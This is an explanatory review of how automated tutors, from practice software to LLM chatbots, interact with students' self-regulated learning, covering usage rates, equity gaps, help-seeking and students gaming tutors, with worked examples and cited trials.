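# Automated tutoring and self-regulated learning: who benefits, who falls behind, and why gaps can widen at scale

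## Self-regulated learning, automated tutors and how a gap can widen

An automated tutor is any software that sets practice, gives feedback or explains a subject without a human tutor. The term covers the maths practice programs that schools have used for decades and chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which can discuss a problem in ordinary language. Self-regulated learning is planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own study. This includes deciding what to study and when, staying focused, and asking for help when it is useful. Part of it is metacognition, which means knowing what one does and does not understand, and acting on that knowledge.

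Self-regulated learning matters for automated tutoring because the software leaves many decisions about studying to the learner. A human tutor arrives at a set time, picks the topic and notices when the student is confused, while most software does nothing until the student opens it. Students who already manage their studying well may therefore benefit more from the same program, which could raise the average score and still widen the gap between them and other students. Whether this happens depends on how students use the tutor and what they would have done otherwise.

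### One homework problem

Psychologists have built several models of self-regulated learning, and *A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) compares six of them. The best one to start with is Barry Zimmerman's cycle of forethought, performance and self-reflection, which is easiest to see in a single piece of homework.

Amina, an invented learner, is fourteen and has one problem left. A shop cuts the price of a jacket by 20%, then cuts the new price by 10%. The jacket now costs £36. What did it cost at first?

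In the forethought phase, before she writes anything, Amina works out what the question is asking, sets herself a goal (finish this one without looking at the worked example) and picks a method. Zimmerman (2002), in *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner*, also includes in this phase her beliefs about whether she can do percentages and whether the effort will pay off, as well as her interest in the subject. The performance phase is the work itself. She leaves her phone in another room, adds 20% to 10%, decides that £36 must be 70% of the original price, and gets £51.43. She loosely tracks how it is going as she works. In the self-reflection phase, she judges her answer by taking 20% off £51.43 and then 10% off what remains, which gives £37.03 instead of £36.

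What she does next depends largely on how she explains the error to herself. If she decides she is bad at maths, another attempt looks pointless, and Zimmerman expects her to react defensively, perhaps by giving up or avoiding the subject. If she blames her method, she has a reason to look for a better one. She can then see that the second discount applied to an already reduced price, so the jacket costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the original price, which was £50. She starts the next problem with a little more confidence and a new habit of asking what each percentage is a percentage of. Zimmerman draws the phases as a cycle because reflecting on one problem changes how she approaches the next.

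Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin divide the same evening differently, into four loosely ordered phases. Winne describes them in *Learning Analytics for Self-Regulated Learning*: surveying the task and its constraints, setting goals and a plan, doing the work with small corrections, and making a larger change, such as rereading the chapter or going to the teacher. Each phase has five parts: conditions, operations, products, evaluations and standards. Amina's conditions are half an hour before dinner and a lesson she only partly remembers. Her operations are the adding and dividing, and her product is £51.43. Her standard is that the two cuts, applied one after the other, must bring the price down to £36. Her evaluation compares the product with this standard and shows that it doesn't meet it.

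Suppose her standard had been to have a number in every box by dinner. She would then have accepted £51.43 and closed the book satisfied. In Winne's terms, she would still have regulated her study, but toward a goal that didn't include understanding percentages. Winne warns that self-regulation can be counterproductive. A tutoring program would have marked £51.43 wrong at once, so software can take over much of the evaluation. It is harder for software to supply the standard. Students who see that an answer is wrong still differ in whether they want to know why or just want the box to turn green.

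Researchers can hear some of this when students think aloud. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics and Student*, recorded ten university students doing so as they solved chemistry problems in two tutoring programs. For each stretch of talk, they noted whether the student was taking in information, planning, acting or realising an error. One student, after an answer was rejected, asked "What's happened?" and looked for a misplaced factor of a thousand. Answers that students entered early in a cycle, while still absorbing the problem, were right less often than later ones. The sample is very small, and a hard step may cause both more rereading and more mistakes, but the pattern is what the models predict.

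### Skill, knowledge, motivation and family

Zimmerman argues that self-regulation is a set of processes rather than a mental ability or a trait that a person has or lacks. People can learn these processes, which include setting near-term goals, managing time and judging one's own methods, but they have to fit them to each task. Panadero describes an experiment in which 50 college students practised basketball free throws. The more of Zimmerman's three phases the researchers trained, the better the students scored. Shooting free throws is very different from learning algebra, but the result counts against the idea that self-regulation is a fixed trait.

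Self-regulation is distinct from three things that tend to come with it. Prior knowledge is what Amina already knows about percentages. Motivation is how much she wants to do the work. Family advantage includes a quiet desk, a parent who remembers algebra and money for lessons. A student can be very good at planning despite being weak at fractions, and being strong at fractions doesn't mean she checks her work.

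The models group the parts of self-regulated learning differently. Zimmerman places confidence and interest inside the forethought phase, while Winne lists knowledge and motivation among the conditions a learner brings to the task. Researchers can still measure knowledge, confidence and motivation separately. Tian, Fang and Li (2018), in *The Effect of Metacognitive Knowledge on Mathematics Performance in Self-Regulated Learning Framework*, gave 569 tenth-grade students in China different instruments for metacognitive knowledge, belief in their own ability and motivation. Metacognitive knowledge, belief in one's ability and intrinsic motivation each predicted mathematics scores.

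In PISA, the international survey of fifteen-year-olds, self-regulated learning tends to go with both family advantage and higher achievement. According to the OECD's *Not all students use learning strategies for sustained lifelong learning* (2024), students from better-off families consistently report more use of key learning strategies and more intrinsic motivation than poorer students. In most school systems, they also report checking for errors, reviewing their homework and asking questions more often. In every country and economy that took part in 2022, students who reached at least the middle levels in mathematics were more confident than low performers about planning their schoolwork and finding resources on their own. These findings rely on self-reports, and confident students may simply describe themselves more favourably.

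These correlations make research on tutors hard to interpret, because most trials recorded earlier test scores or family background but not self-regulation. Suppose such a trial finds that high scorers gained more. They may have planned and checked their work better, or they may equally have already known the fractions that the lesson assumed. In the second case, a course on study habits would not help the other students. Self-regulation is also hard to measure, since questionnaires record general beliefs and behaviour in software logs can mislead. Lyu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, found that study styles in a test-preparation app predicted who kept practising but not who later answered correctly without help.

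### What each kind of tutor leaves to the learner

Plain practice software sets questions and marks the answers. A teacher usually assigns it, and the learner decides little beyond when to do it, how hard to try and whether to read the correction.

An intelligent tutoring system follows the student's work step by step, estimates which skills the student has mastered and picks the next problem accordingly. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these systems as adaptive problem sets with feedback and hints. The system takes over choosing the difficulty and much of the checking, but the student still decides when to start and stop, whether to ask for a hint, and whether to think about the hint or click straight through to the last one.

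Massive open online courses can enrol thousands of people at once. They have a fixed syllabus, and software marks the quizzes. Students often don't have to attend at set times. It is up to them to start, spread the work over the weeks, go back over lectures they didn't understand and finish the course.

LLM tutors vary in how much they leave the student to decide. Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, takes students through predefined lessons. Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, can generate problems on whatever the student wants to learn, which helps most if the student has some idea of what they should learn. A general-purpose chatbot leaves almost everything to the student, including how much of the answer to read before trying the problem, whether to believe it, and when they have understood enough to stop. Amina could paste in the jacket problem and get the answer,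 £50, with a clear derivation in a few seconds. She could also paste in her own working and ask where it goes wrong.

*An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) gives some idea of which decisions students think about. It asked 225 computing students for the one strategy that worked best for getting useful results from an LLM. Of the 111 mentions of strategies in their answers, 46 were about giving the model detailed context, 16 were about checking its output, and three were about setting a goal before prompting. The question asked about prompting rather than learning, so some students surely plan and check but didn't mention it. Still, forethought is a very small part of what these students regard as skilful use.

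Human tutors do some of this regulating for the student. Vanacore and colleagues review research in which expert tutors prompted students to assess their own understanding, and these prompts were associated with larger gains. An LLM tutor could ask the same questions if its designers built that in. Evidence so far is limited, but in one qualitative evaluation that Vanacore and colleagues cite, researchers found that Khanmigo did not support metacognitive skills in language learning.

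### When the explanations are good enough

People long worried that automated tutors taught badly. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM tutors with human experts at preparing students for the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school. Students took a 27-question test in either quantitative or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test without help. The analysis covers 2,383 people.

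On average, the AI tutors and the human tutors produced equivalent gains. The average gain with AI tutors was 0.58 percentage points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.03, and the researchers had set the margin for equivalence at 4.09 points either way. AI tutoring beat the unrelated videos by about six points, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

The result has limitations. Only 140 of the sessions had a human tutor, and on its own, the verbal section did not meet the test for equivalence. Students took the second test straight after the hour, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. And because no group worked through practice problems alone, some of the six points may come from an hour of practice with any sort of guidance. Average running costs ranged from about seven cents a session for the cheapest model to $21 for the most expensive,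 but Northcutt and colleagues could not detect any difference in learning among the twelve AI tutors they compared across both sections. If students learn about as much in an hour from a seven-cent tutor as from a human expert, the quality of explanations is no longer the only constraint on what they learn.

However, the study held constant most of what Zimmerman calls forethought, leaving students little of it to do themselves. The participants had volunteered for a paid session with an hour set aside. The AI tutor drew up a lesson plan from each student's mistakes and allotted all sixty minutes, and the application supplied another practice problem whenever the student finished one.

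The researchers also excluded 186 sessions, roughly 8% of the otherwise usable AI sessions, because the student sent fewer than three messages, tried fewer than three problems or gave fewer than five practice answers. Restoring almost all of them changed the difference from human tutors only slightly, from −0.58 to −0.43, so the exclusion does not undermine the main result. But some people will evidently spend an hour with a capable tutor and barely use it, even when they are paid to take part. Among students in the quantitative analysis, ten more correct practice problems went with about 5.6 points of extra gain, after adjustment for starting score. This is a correlation, and quick learners get more problems right, but it suggests that the student's own activity matters, and that is what varies most when students aren't paid.

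### A simple accounting

Outside a study, someone has to decide to open the tutor and then keep going. A rough sum keeps track of the pieces:

**gain = chance of use × hours if used × gain per hour − learning lost from displaced activities**

The first two terms multiply to give the average dose, the amount of tutoring a student actually completes. The third is how much that student gains per hour. The last accounts for whatever the tutoring replaced, such as a lesson, a chapter of reading or a teacher's time. Gains are in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for test scores. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a student in the middle of the class up about four percentile points.

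Two hypothetical learners attend a school that offers an automated tutor. A plans and monitors well and is already ahead of B, who does neither. A has a 0.8 chance of using the tutor, would use it for 20 hours, and would gain 0.01 SD per hour, so A's expected gain is 0.8 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.16 SD. B has a 0.4 chance of using it, would use it for 10 hours, and would gain 0.005 SD per hour, so B's expected gain is 0.02 SD.

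Each of A's advantages is only twofold, but multiplied together they make an eightfold difference. The table shows what happens when parts of the example change.

| Situation | A's gain (SD) | B's gain (SD) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor on offer, nothing displaced | 0.16 | 0.02 | +0.14 |
| Same, but each loses 0.05 to displacement | 0.11 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| B becomes as likely as A to use the tutor | 0.16 | 0.04 | +0.12 |
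| Both get 20 certain hours, nothing displaced | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

Getting B to log in as often as A doubles B's gain but barely changes the gap. If both are guaranteed the full 20 hours, B gains five times as much as at the start, but the gap still widens by 0.10 because A gains twice as much per hour. Equal access and even equal time are not enough to produce equal benefit when the gain per hour differs.

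B's figures, including the −0.03 SD in the displacement row, are averages over many students like B. If the tutor displaces nothing, four in ten of these students use it and gain 0.05 SD each, and the other six gain nothing. Suppose instead that the school cuts a lesson worth 0.05 SD to every student to make room for the tutor. The four who use the tutor have no net gain or loss, and the six who never open it lose 0.05 SD. (If the tutor takes time only from the students who use it, the non-users lose nothing and the average changes.) The average of −0.03 doesn't show this difference between users and non-users. Neither does an intention-to-treat effect, which most trials report, because it averages over everyone who was offered the tutor, whether or not they used it.

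The formula is crude. The twentieth hour probably teaches less than the first, and the terms affect each other, since a student who sees progress is more likely to come back. But it shows that the same change in the achievement gap, the difference in average scores between two groups, can reflect quite different outcomes, which a school that looked only at the gap could not tell apart. If students like A start half a standard deviation ahead, the gap grows to 0.64 in both of the table's first two rows. In one case B has learned a little more than without the tutor, and in the other B would have been better off without it.

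A narrowing gap is also ambiguous. B may catch up by gaining more than A, which is what everyone hopes for. But if the tutor displaces good independent study that was worth 0.15 SD to A, and displaces nothing for B, A might net 0.01 SD and B 0.02. The gap would then narrow even though both had gained very little.

### Amplification or compensation

The opening pages of *StudentBench* present two competing expectations about automated tutors. One is that tutors amplify existing skill. Northcutt and colleagues imagine a loop in which teaching technology makes people more capable, and more capable people then make better use of the technology. If that is right, students who regulate their study well should start more often, stay longer and do more with each hour than other students. The researchers tested whether the technology teaches, but not whether better learners use it better.

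The other expectation is that tutors compensate for what a student lacks. One-to-one tuition has always gone mainly to families who can pay for it, and a tutor that costs cents would make access depend less on income. A tutor could also compensate for weak self-regulation. A program that plans the session, marks each step and prompts the student to work out what went wrong does for B what A already does alone, so B should gain more from it. Zimmerman describes a student called Tracy who sets no goals, crams just before the exam and asks nobody for help because she is afraid of "looking stupid". A program that she could ask for help in private, as often as she needs, might suit her very well. But she already puts off her maths, so she might put off using the tutor too.

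Both expectations can be right at once, because one concerns the gain per hour and the other concerns the hours of use. Suppose the tutor compensates so well that an hour is worth 0.015 SD to B and only 0.01 SD to A. If use is voluntary and follows the old pattern, B gains 0.4 × 10 × 0.015 = 0.06 SD and A gains 0.16 SD, so the gap widens. If both are certain to complete 20 hours, B gains 0.30 SD and A gains 0.20 SD, so the gap narrows. The only difference between the two cases is who controls the hours, so a trial with a fixed timetable and a trial of a free download could reach opposite results and both be correct.

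*StudentBench* provides some evidence about gain per hour. Northcutt and colleagues split the quantitative students into four groups by starting score. AI tutoring clearly beat the unrelated videos in the two lowest groups, while the comparison in the top group was inconclusive. This weakly supports compensation, because high scorers had less room to improve and the comparison groups held only 16 to 29 students each. The maths test also measured prior knowledge rather than self-regulation, so students who regulate badly may have been in any of the four groups.

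Help may also have a drawback that an immediate test would not reveal. Zimmerman argued that even if teachers could accommodate every student's limitations all day long, their help might undermine the student's growing capacity to self-regulate. Software could have the same effect. If the program always plans B's session and catches B's errors, B's marks may rise while the program is there, but B may be no better at working without it.

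## Who uses the tutor, and how much

When the tutor is optional, how much students use it depends largely on their habits of planning and persistence. They have to start using it, remember to come back the next week, keep going when the problems get hard, and finish by a deadline that nobody enforces.

Small differences in these habits add up over a school year. Suppose two students who are equally good at maths start using a program in the first week of a 30-week year, and each gives up for good the first time they skip a week. If one has a 95% chance of coming back each week and the other has an 80% chance, the first will use the program for about 16 weeks on average and the second for five. At half an hour a week, the first gets nearly eight hours of practice, about three times the second's two and a half. Real students skip weeks and return, so this is only a rough illustration.

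### The 5 percent problem

Companies that make practice software often report results for students who used it as recommended. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt collected several of these results for maths programs common in American schools. The gains were 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. In the Khan Academy study, 4.7% of students had used the program as recommended.

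Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill, in *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, followed 181,359 students in grades 3 to 8 through the 2020–21 school year. All three worked for Khan Academy, which advised teachers to give students at least 30 minutes a week on MAP Accelerator. Only 8,587 students (4.7%) reached that level. Another 9% averaged 15 to 29 minutes, 45% averaged less than 15, and 41% did not use it at all. In the under-15 group, the median student spent 1.7 hours on the program all year. The share reaching 30 minutes was similar the next year, at 18,009 of 329,957 students, or 5.5% (Khan Academy, 2023).

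The heaviest users reportedly gained 0.26 SD more than students who averaged under 15 minutes, and the 15-to-29-minute group gained 0.15 SD more. If both figures are right and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all 181,359 students is about 0.047 × 0.26 + 0.089 × 0.15, or 0.026 SD. That would move the median student up by about one percentile point. A company can therefore accurately report a large gain among the heaviest users of a program that barely changes a district's average.

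The rate can be much higher than five percent. Holly Korbey reports in *The Practice Problem* (Education Next, 2025) that about 60% of i-Ready's students in the early grades got the recommended amount of practice, falling to around 40% by middle school. i-Ready's maker recommends using it as part of ordinary lessons, which probably helps.

### Who the heavy users are

In Washington, DC, the students who used the maths program Zearn most were better off than their peers. In *Efficacy Analysis of Zearn Math in DC Public Schools*, which Zearn published itself, Szatrowski, Rickel and Rosemond (2022) analysed 990 students who completed at least three lessons a week. Only 16% of them were "at risk", compared with 45% of students in the district. This category includes homeless children, children in foster care and those whose families receive certain benefits. Black or Latino students made up 47%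 of the heavy users and 78% of the district.

Holt contrasts this with the Khan Academy study, which showed no particular pattern across groups. If anything, its heavy users were slightly more likely to attend poor schools. Of the students who reached 30 minutes a week, 56% attended schools where at least three-quarters of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 52% of the whole sample. Districts with many English learners accounted for 24% of the heavy users but only 7% of the sample. Black students, however, made up 12% of the sample and 8% of the heavy users.

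Students in districts with many English learners spent more time on the tutor, but Grimaldi and colleagues could not confirm a benefit there. These students progressed on about 5.3 skills per hour, compared with 8.9 in districts with few English learners. A disadvantaged group can therefore spend more time on a tutor while learning less per hour.

These figures describe family background or the school a child attends, not self-regulation. Some of the difference in Washington also lies between schools rather than between students. Szatrowski and colleagues found the heaviest use in the city's wealthiest wards and highest-achieving schools. In 2020–21, as many as 43% of students at some schools completed three lessons a week, but a year later the highest share at any school was 11%. Children's study habits are unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so the change probably came from the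 schools, perhaps as they moved away from pandemic teaching.

### Motivation, teachers, homes and design

Holt considers several reasons why use varies so much, including motivation. Hilary Yamtich, a teacher in Oakland, pointed out that motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Another Zearn study found that heavy users more often believed they could improve at maths. The researchers concluded that using the program had encouraged this belief, but it is just as plausible that students who already held it practised more.

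A Harvard study of DreamBox found that the practices of teachers and schools explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences did. Some teachers choose a program themselves and build it into lessons, while others receive it from the district and mention it occasionally. Some children also have a parent who reminds them to practise and has time to help.

The software itself may also suit strong students better. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the non-profit WestEd, watched a program ask a seventh-grader to "isolate the variable" using "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". The girl didn't understand the question, and the program gave her no way to look up the words. In another classroom, students rarely watched the explanatory videos because the program counted each one as a hint and took off points.

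A program's design can also change how much persistence a student needs. Korbey describes a Minnesota mother whose two children had homework on IXL. The program assigned more problems after wrong answers, so an assignment that took a strong student 20 minutes could take a weak one three hours. Her son, who has dyslexia, rushed and guessed so he could go out to play, which got him more problems. This is one family's account, but any program that requires a set level of mastery will tend to give longer assignments to students who make more mistakes. A student who gives up after an hour may therefore have shown more persistence than one who finishes in 20 minutes.

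### Tutoring on request

The clearest evidence on voluntary use comes from a study of human tutors. In spring 2021, a network of charter schools in California offered 7,000 middle and high school students free, unlimited tutoring by chat. Students could ask about any core subject from a phone or computer. As with a chatbot, they got help only if they asked for it.

Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025) found in *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* that only 19% of students ever used the tutoring service without extra encouragement. Among students who had passed all their courses the previous autumn, 22.7% logged on at least once, compared with 11.6% of those who hadn't. The study's supplementary materials show almost no difference by family income, at least as measured by eligibility for free or cheaper lunches, with 18.8% of eligible students logging on and 18.3% of the others. Use differed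 more by gender, at 23% of girls and 15% of boys.

The gap in use was related to earlier achievement, not poverty. Weak self-regulation could explain this, since students who plan badly are more likely to fail courses and less likely to seek out a tutor. But the researchers did not measure self-regulation, and failing students may also have had less time, been more embarrassed, or understood too little to ask a question.

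An experiment tested whether reminders would help by randomly dividing 4,763 students into four groups. One group received letters and emails encouraging them to use the tutoring, in another the parents received letters and text messages, in a third both students and parents were contacted, and the last group got nothing. Messaging students alone made no difference, but messaging both students and parents raised the share of students who used the tutoring by 46%. Among students who had failed a course, the combined messages raised use by 14 percentage points, enough to bring them level with the other students. This suggests that the original gap existed partly because these students lacked something an adult's reminder could supply.

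Even with messages to the whole family, only about a quarter of students ever logged on. These messages made students about four percentage points more likely to pass all their spring courses than messages to students alone. But the estimated benefit was almost the same for students who had failed a course in the autumn as for those who hadn't, so closing the gap in first use did not visibly close the gap in passing, although both estimates were imprecise. Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson argue in Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* that struggling students need more help than their classmates, which equal use does not provide.

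Approaching families individually doesn't guarantee that students will start, either. In a Toronto trial, teachers identified struggling students, and the researchers offered the parents of a randomly selected group online tutoring at home to support the students' practice on Khan Academy. Only 45% of this group had a first session in the first year, according to *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (2026).

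### A reading tutor with time set aside

Use can be low even when schools or clubs are responsible for providing the sessions. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor for children in grades 1 to 5. Schools or after-school clubs were supposed to give every child at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some children worked on the platform alone, while others worked in small groups with a human tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The human tutors were program staff in the after-school trial and, in the other trial, middle school students who did well in English.

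| | After-school trial | In-school trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Working alone: ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Working alone: average minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a human tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Effect of the human tutor on reading scores (SD) | −0.05 | −0.13 |

Neither effect on reading was statistically distinguishable from zero. The human tutors raised use even though a check-in and a follow-up discussion left only about 15 minutes of each session for the platform. Children with a tutor also read 71% more stories in one trial and 80% more in the other, but use was very low to begin with. The extra time totaled about 22 minutes over the after-school trial and 98 minutes over the in-school one, while the provider recommends 30 minutes every week. The one-minute increase in the after-school trial was only borderline significant.

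The trials therefore show little about whether the platform can teach reading. Robinson made the same point in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), saying the children never got close to the dose they needed. The human tutors didn't detectably change whether a child ever used the platform. They mainly increased use among children who would have used it anyway.

Among children working alone, those who used the platform tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. Robinson and colleagues note that staff may have deliberately given some children different support. Poor planning by a six-year-old is also an unlikely reason for a missed log-in during a scheduled session. At one of the two schools in the in-school trial, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, compared with three at the other. The 18-minute average comes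 from only 13 children, but both schools used the same software, so how each school ran the sessions probably explains much of the difference.

### Open online courses

Massive open online courses are a purer test of self-regulation, because most learners are adults with no teacher supervising them. *Self-Regulated Learning Strategies Predict Learner Behavior and Goal Attainment in Massive Open Online Courses* (Kizilcec, Pérez-Sanagustín and Maldonado, 2017) combined survey answers from 4,831 learners in six courses with records of their activity. Learners who said they set goals and planned their work were more likely to achieve what they wanted from the course. Those who reported stronger self-regulation overall were more likely to return to earlier material, especially assessments.

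Seeking help was associated with lower success, but this doesn't show that asking for help is harmful. People ask more when they are struggling, and a course with thousands of learners may have nobody to answer. The results also rely on self-reports, and people who complete a survey are probably more organised than those who don't.

Social background matters in these courses too. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) examined 68 courses from Harvard and MIT and found that American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Participants with more social and economic resources were also more likely to earn a certificate, and the differences were larger among teenagers and young adults.

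If planning causes people to finish, getting them to plan should raise completion. *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about a quarter of a million students in 247 courses. Short exercises in self-regulation, such as writing down when and where to study, increased activity in the first few weeks but did not raise completion. Perhaps planning matters less than the surveys suggest, or perhaps a few minutes of writing at the start does little to build a habit that learners need every week. A better first week adds almost nothing to the sum at the start of this section unless it also makes learners more likely to return the next week.

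### What heavy use does and doesn't explain

Heavy users might have improved without the software. In the Khan Academy study, students who did more maths practice also improved more in reading, which the program didn't teach. Grimaldi and colleagues took this as a sign that heavy users had other advantages, such as support at home. They subtracted the difference in reading from the difference in maths, which left 0.26 SD. This removes advantages that help equally in both subjects but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't account for a particularly good maths teacher or a student's enthusiasm for maths.

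A randomised trial of Zearn gives more reason for caution. In *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, Pane, Doss and colleagues randomly assigned 64 Texas schools either to use Zearn or to carry on as usual. After two years, the Zearn schools scored 0.07 SD higher on the state test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zearn had found differences of 0.27 to 0.40 SD when it matched students who met its usage goals with similar students who didn't. The trial's estimate is smaller partly because it included students who hardly used the program, and because the other schools had their own maths software. But Pane and colleagues argue that the matched comparisons are probably too favourable. Students with the same test score but very different amounts of practice are likely to differ in motivation, teaching or both.

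This bias can exaggerate a program's effect on inequality. If advantaged students use the program more but would have improved anyway, it widens the gap less than the figures for heavy users imply.

Weaker students sometimes use tutors more than stronger students do. In one 2025 university trial, students with lower school grades tended to use the tutor more. Students who know they are behind have a reason to practise, while those who already understand the material may sensibly skip the practice.

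Students only partly control how much they use a tutor at school. Grimaldi and colleagues found that 57% of the variation in minutes of use lay between teachers, schools and districts, and 43% among students with the same teacher. Bogdan Yamkovenko, Khan Academy's head of efficacy research, writes in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that students usually don't decide how long they spend on such a platform. The 57% may overstate teachers' influence, because a class full of organised students is easier to keep practising. But schools can clearly change how much students use a tutor. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that supervised sessions in India raised use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week.

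Self-regulation therefore explains the most about how much students use a tutor when they choose their own hours, as with open courses, tutoring on request and chatbots at home. In a classroom, it affects what students do with the program more than how long they use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that 96% of students in compulsory maths sessions tried the AI tutor Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

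## Noticing confusion, asking for help and gaming the tutor

Students who spend an hour with the same tutoring program can learn very different amounts, partly because they respond differently to mistakes. The program can mark an answer wrong and offer a hint, but the student still has to want the hint, think about it and try again.

### From a mistake to useful help

Amina, the invented student, calculated that a jacket costing £36 after cuts of 20% and then 10% originally cost £51.43. To get useful help, she has to notice that her answer is wrong, judge that she needs help, ask a question, work through the reply, and then try again alone. Weak self-regulation can stop her at any of these steps.

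Practice software marks each answer right or wrong, although a student working on paper with a chatbot open beside her still has to check for herself. But a red cross shows only that the number is wrong, not why. Amina may decide that she mistyped it when she doesn't understand what happens when one percentage cut follows another.

A student relies on metacognition to judge whether she needs help. If she overrates her understanding, she will keep entering variations of the same answer, and if she underrates it, she will ask for a hint before thinking about the problem.

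Asking a good question is hard because it requires some idea of what has gone wrong. Unless Amina already suspects that adding 20% and 10% is her mistake, she can't ask why it's wrong and can only write that she doesn't get it. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that students often struggled to come up with questions for Khanmigo, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

She then has to keep the hint, the problem and her own working in mind at once. If the hint is that the second cut applies to the reduced price, she has to connect this to her sum, in which she took both cuts off the full price. With a chatbot, she also has to judge whether the reply is right. Most of the computing students in Ibitoye and Popoola's survey said they had received incorrect or confusing answers from LLMs.

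Trying again alone is the easiest step to skip, because the program moves on once Amina enters the right answer, and she has a little less homework left. But until she solves a similar problem without help, neither she nor her teacher has much evidence that she can.

Even when help is one click away, many students never ask for it. In *Investigating Self-regulated Learning Sequences within a Generative AI-based Intelligent Tutoring System*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 110 university students who had to choose suitable food and drinks in a nutrition program with an "Ask AI" button. Only 62 ever used it. One group of 18 typically asked about five times, and the other 44 asked about twice.

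Students asked some questions to get facts, such as the effects of sodium and potassium, and others to check their own understanding, such as whether a drink that contains carbohydrate can still be sugar-free. Gao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the purpose of students' questions and how well the students performed, although checking one's understanding looks more like good self-regulation. Some students who never asked a question may have found the task easy.

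### Asking too little and asking too much

Asking for help can be part of good self-regulation or a way to avoid it. Instrumental help-seeking means asking for just enough help to continue alone, while executive help-seeking means asking someone or something else to do the task. Amina's request is instrumental if she asks what the 10% is a percentage of, and executive if she asks for the original price.

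Software often offers both kinds of help through the same button. In the Apprentice Tutors, a set of maths programs described in *Visualizing Intelligent Tutor Interactions for Responsive Pedagogy* (2024), the first hint points to the box that needs filling, the second rephrases the question and the third gives the answer. Students who click through to the answer can treat it as a worked example and work out why it is right, or they can just type it in and learn little. The record of clicks is almost the same in both cases.

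Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger, Ido Roll and their colleagues did much of the early research on these habits, studying how students used hints in tutoring systems. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work. Aleven's group found that some students used hints heavily on problems they could have solved alone, which researchers call help abuse. The group also found help avoidance, which means not asking for available help when stuck. Later studies found help avoidance in many subjects and programs.

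Students avoid help for several reasons. Price and colleagues found that some beginner programmers doubted that the software's hints would be useful, while others wanted to be independent. Wanting to manage alone is sometimes good judgement, so students who rarely ask for hints don't necessarily regulate their learning badly. More worryingly, Muir and Conati found that students with low prior knowledge, who probably needed hints most, looked at them less often. But these students differed in what they knew, and they may have planned and monitored their work as well as anyone else.

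Roll and colleagues gave students feedback on how they used help. The students became better at seeking help but learned no more of the subject, which suggests that poor help-seeking may not be the main obstacle to learning. Perhaps the hints weren't good enough, or perhaps good help-seeking is more a sign of a capable student than a cause of learning.

Giving students help before they ask may work better. Maniktala and colleagues changed a logic tutor so that unrequested hints appeared as partly worked steps within the student's own work. In the comparison version, unrequested hints appeared as text messages when the student had been inactive. The worked steps led students with low prior proficiency to write shorter proofs in less time on a later test. This suggests that at least some weaker students can use help well once they have it.

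### Gaming the system

Gaming the system means getting answers accepted by exploiting hints or guessing, without learning the material. A student might click through to the last hint or try every option in a menu until one turns green. Researchers noticed similar behaviour in computer-based lessons in the 1970s, and Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett, Koedinger and a colleague named it in 2004.

*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research. Students who game more tend to get lower grades and learn less, though some may game because they are already lost. The design of the software also matters. In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues found that features such as poorly designed toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as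 student traits such as interest in maths. The same student may therefore game one program but not another.

Gaming may be either a lack of self-regulation or a form of it, since a student who only wants to finish the exercises by dinner is still pursuing a goal. Baker and colleagues have described gaming as "self-regulated non-learning".

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in think-aloud recordings, apparently from the same ten chemistry students whom Borchers and colleagues studied. Zhang's team divided the software's logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 (33%) involved gaming. Many earlier studies found 3 to 10%, but 20 to 40% is typical of tutors that, like this one, break problems into steps and offer hints.

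The students were still engaged while they gamed the tutor. They spoke an average of 105 words per gaming clip, compared with 74 in the other clips. They were reading or restating the problem, a hint or feedback in 46% of the gaming clips, compared with 24% of the others. They remarked on errors a little more often (26% against 19%) and planned a little less often (21% against 27%).

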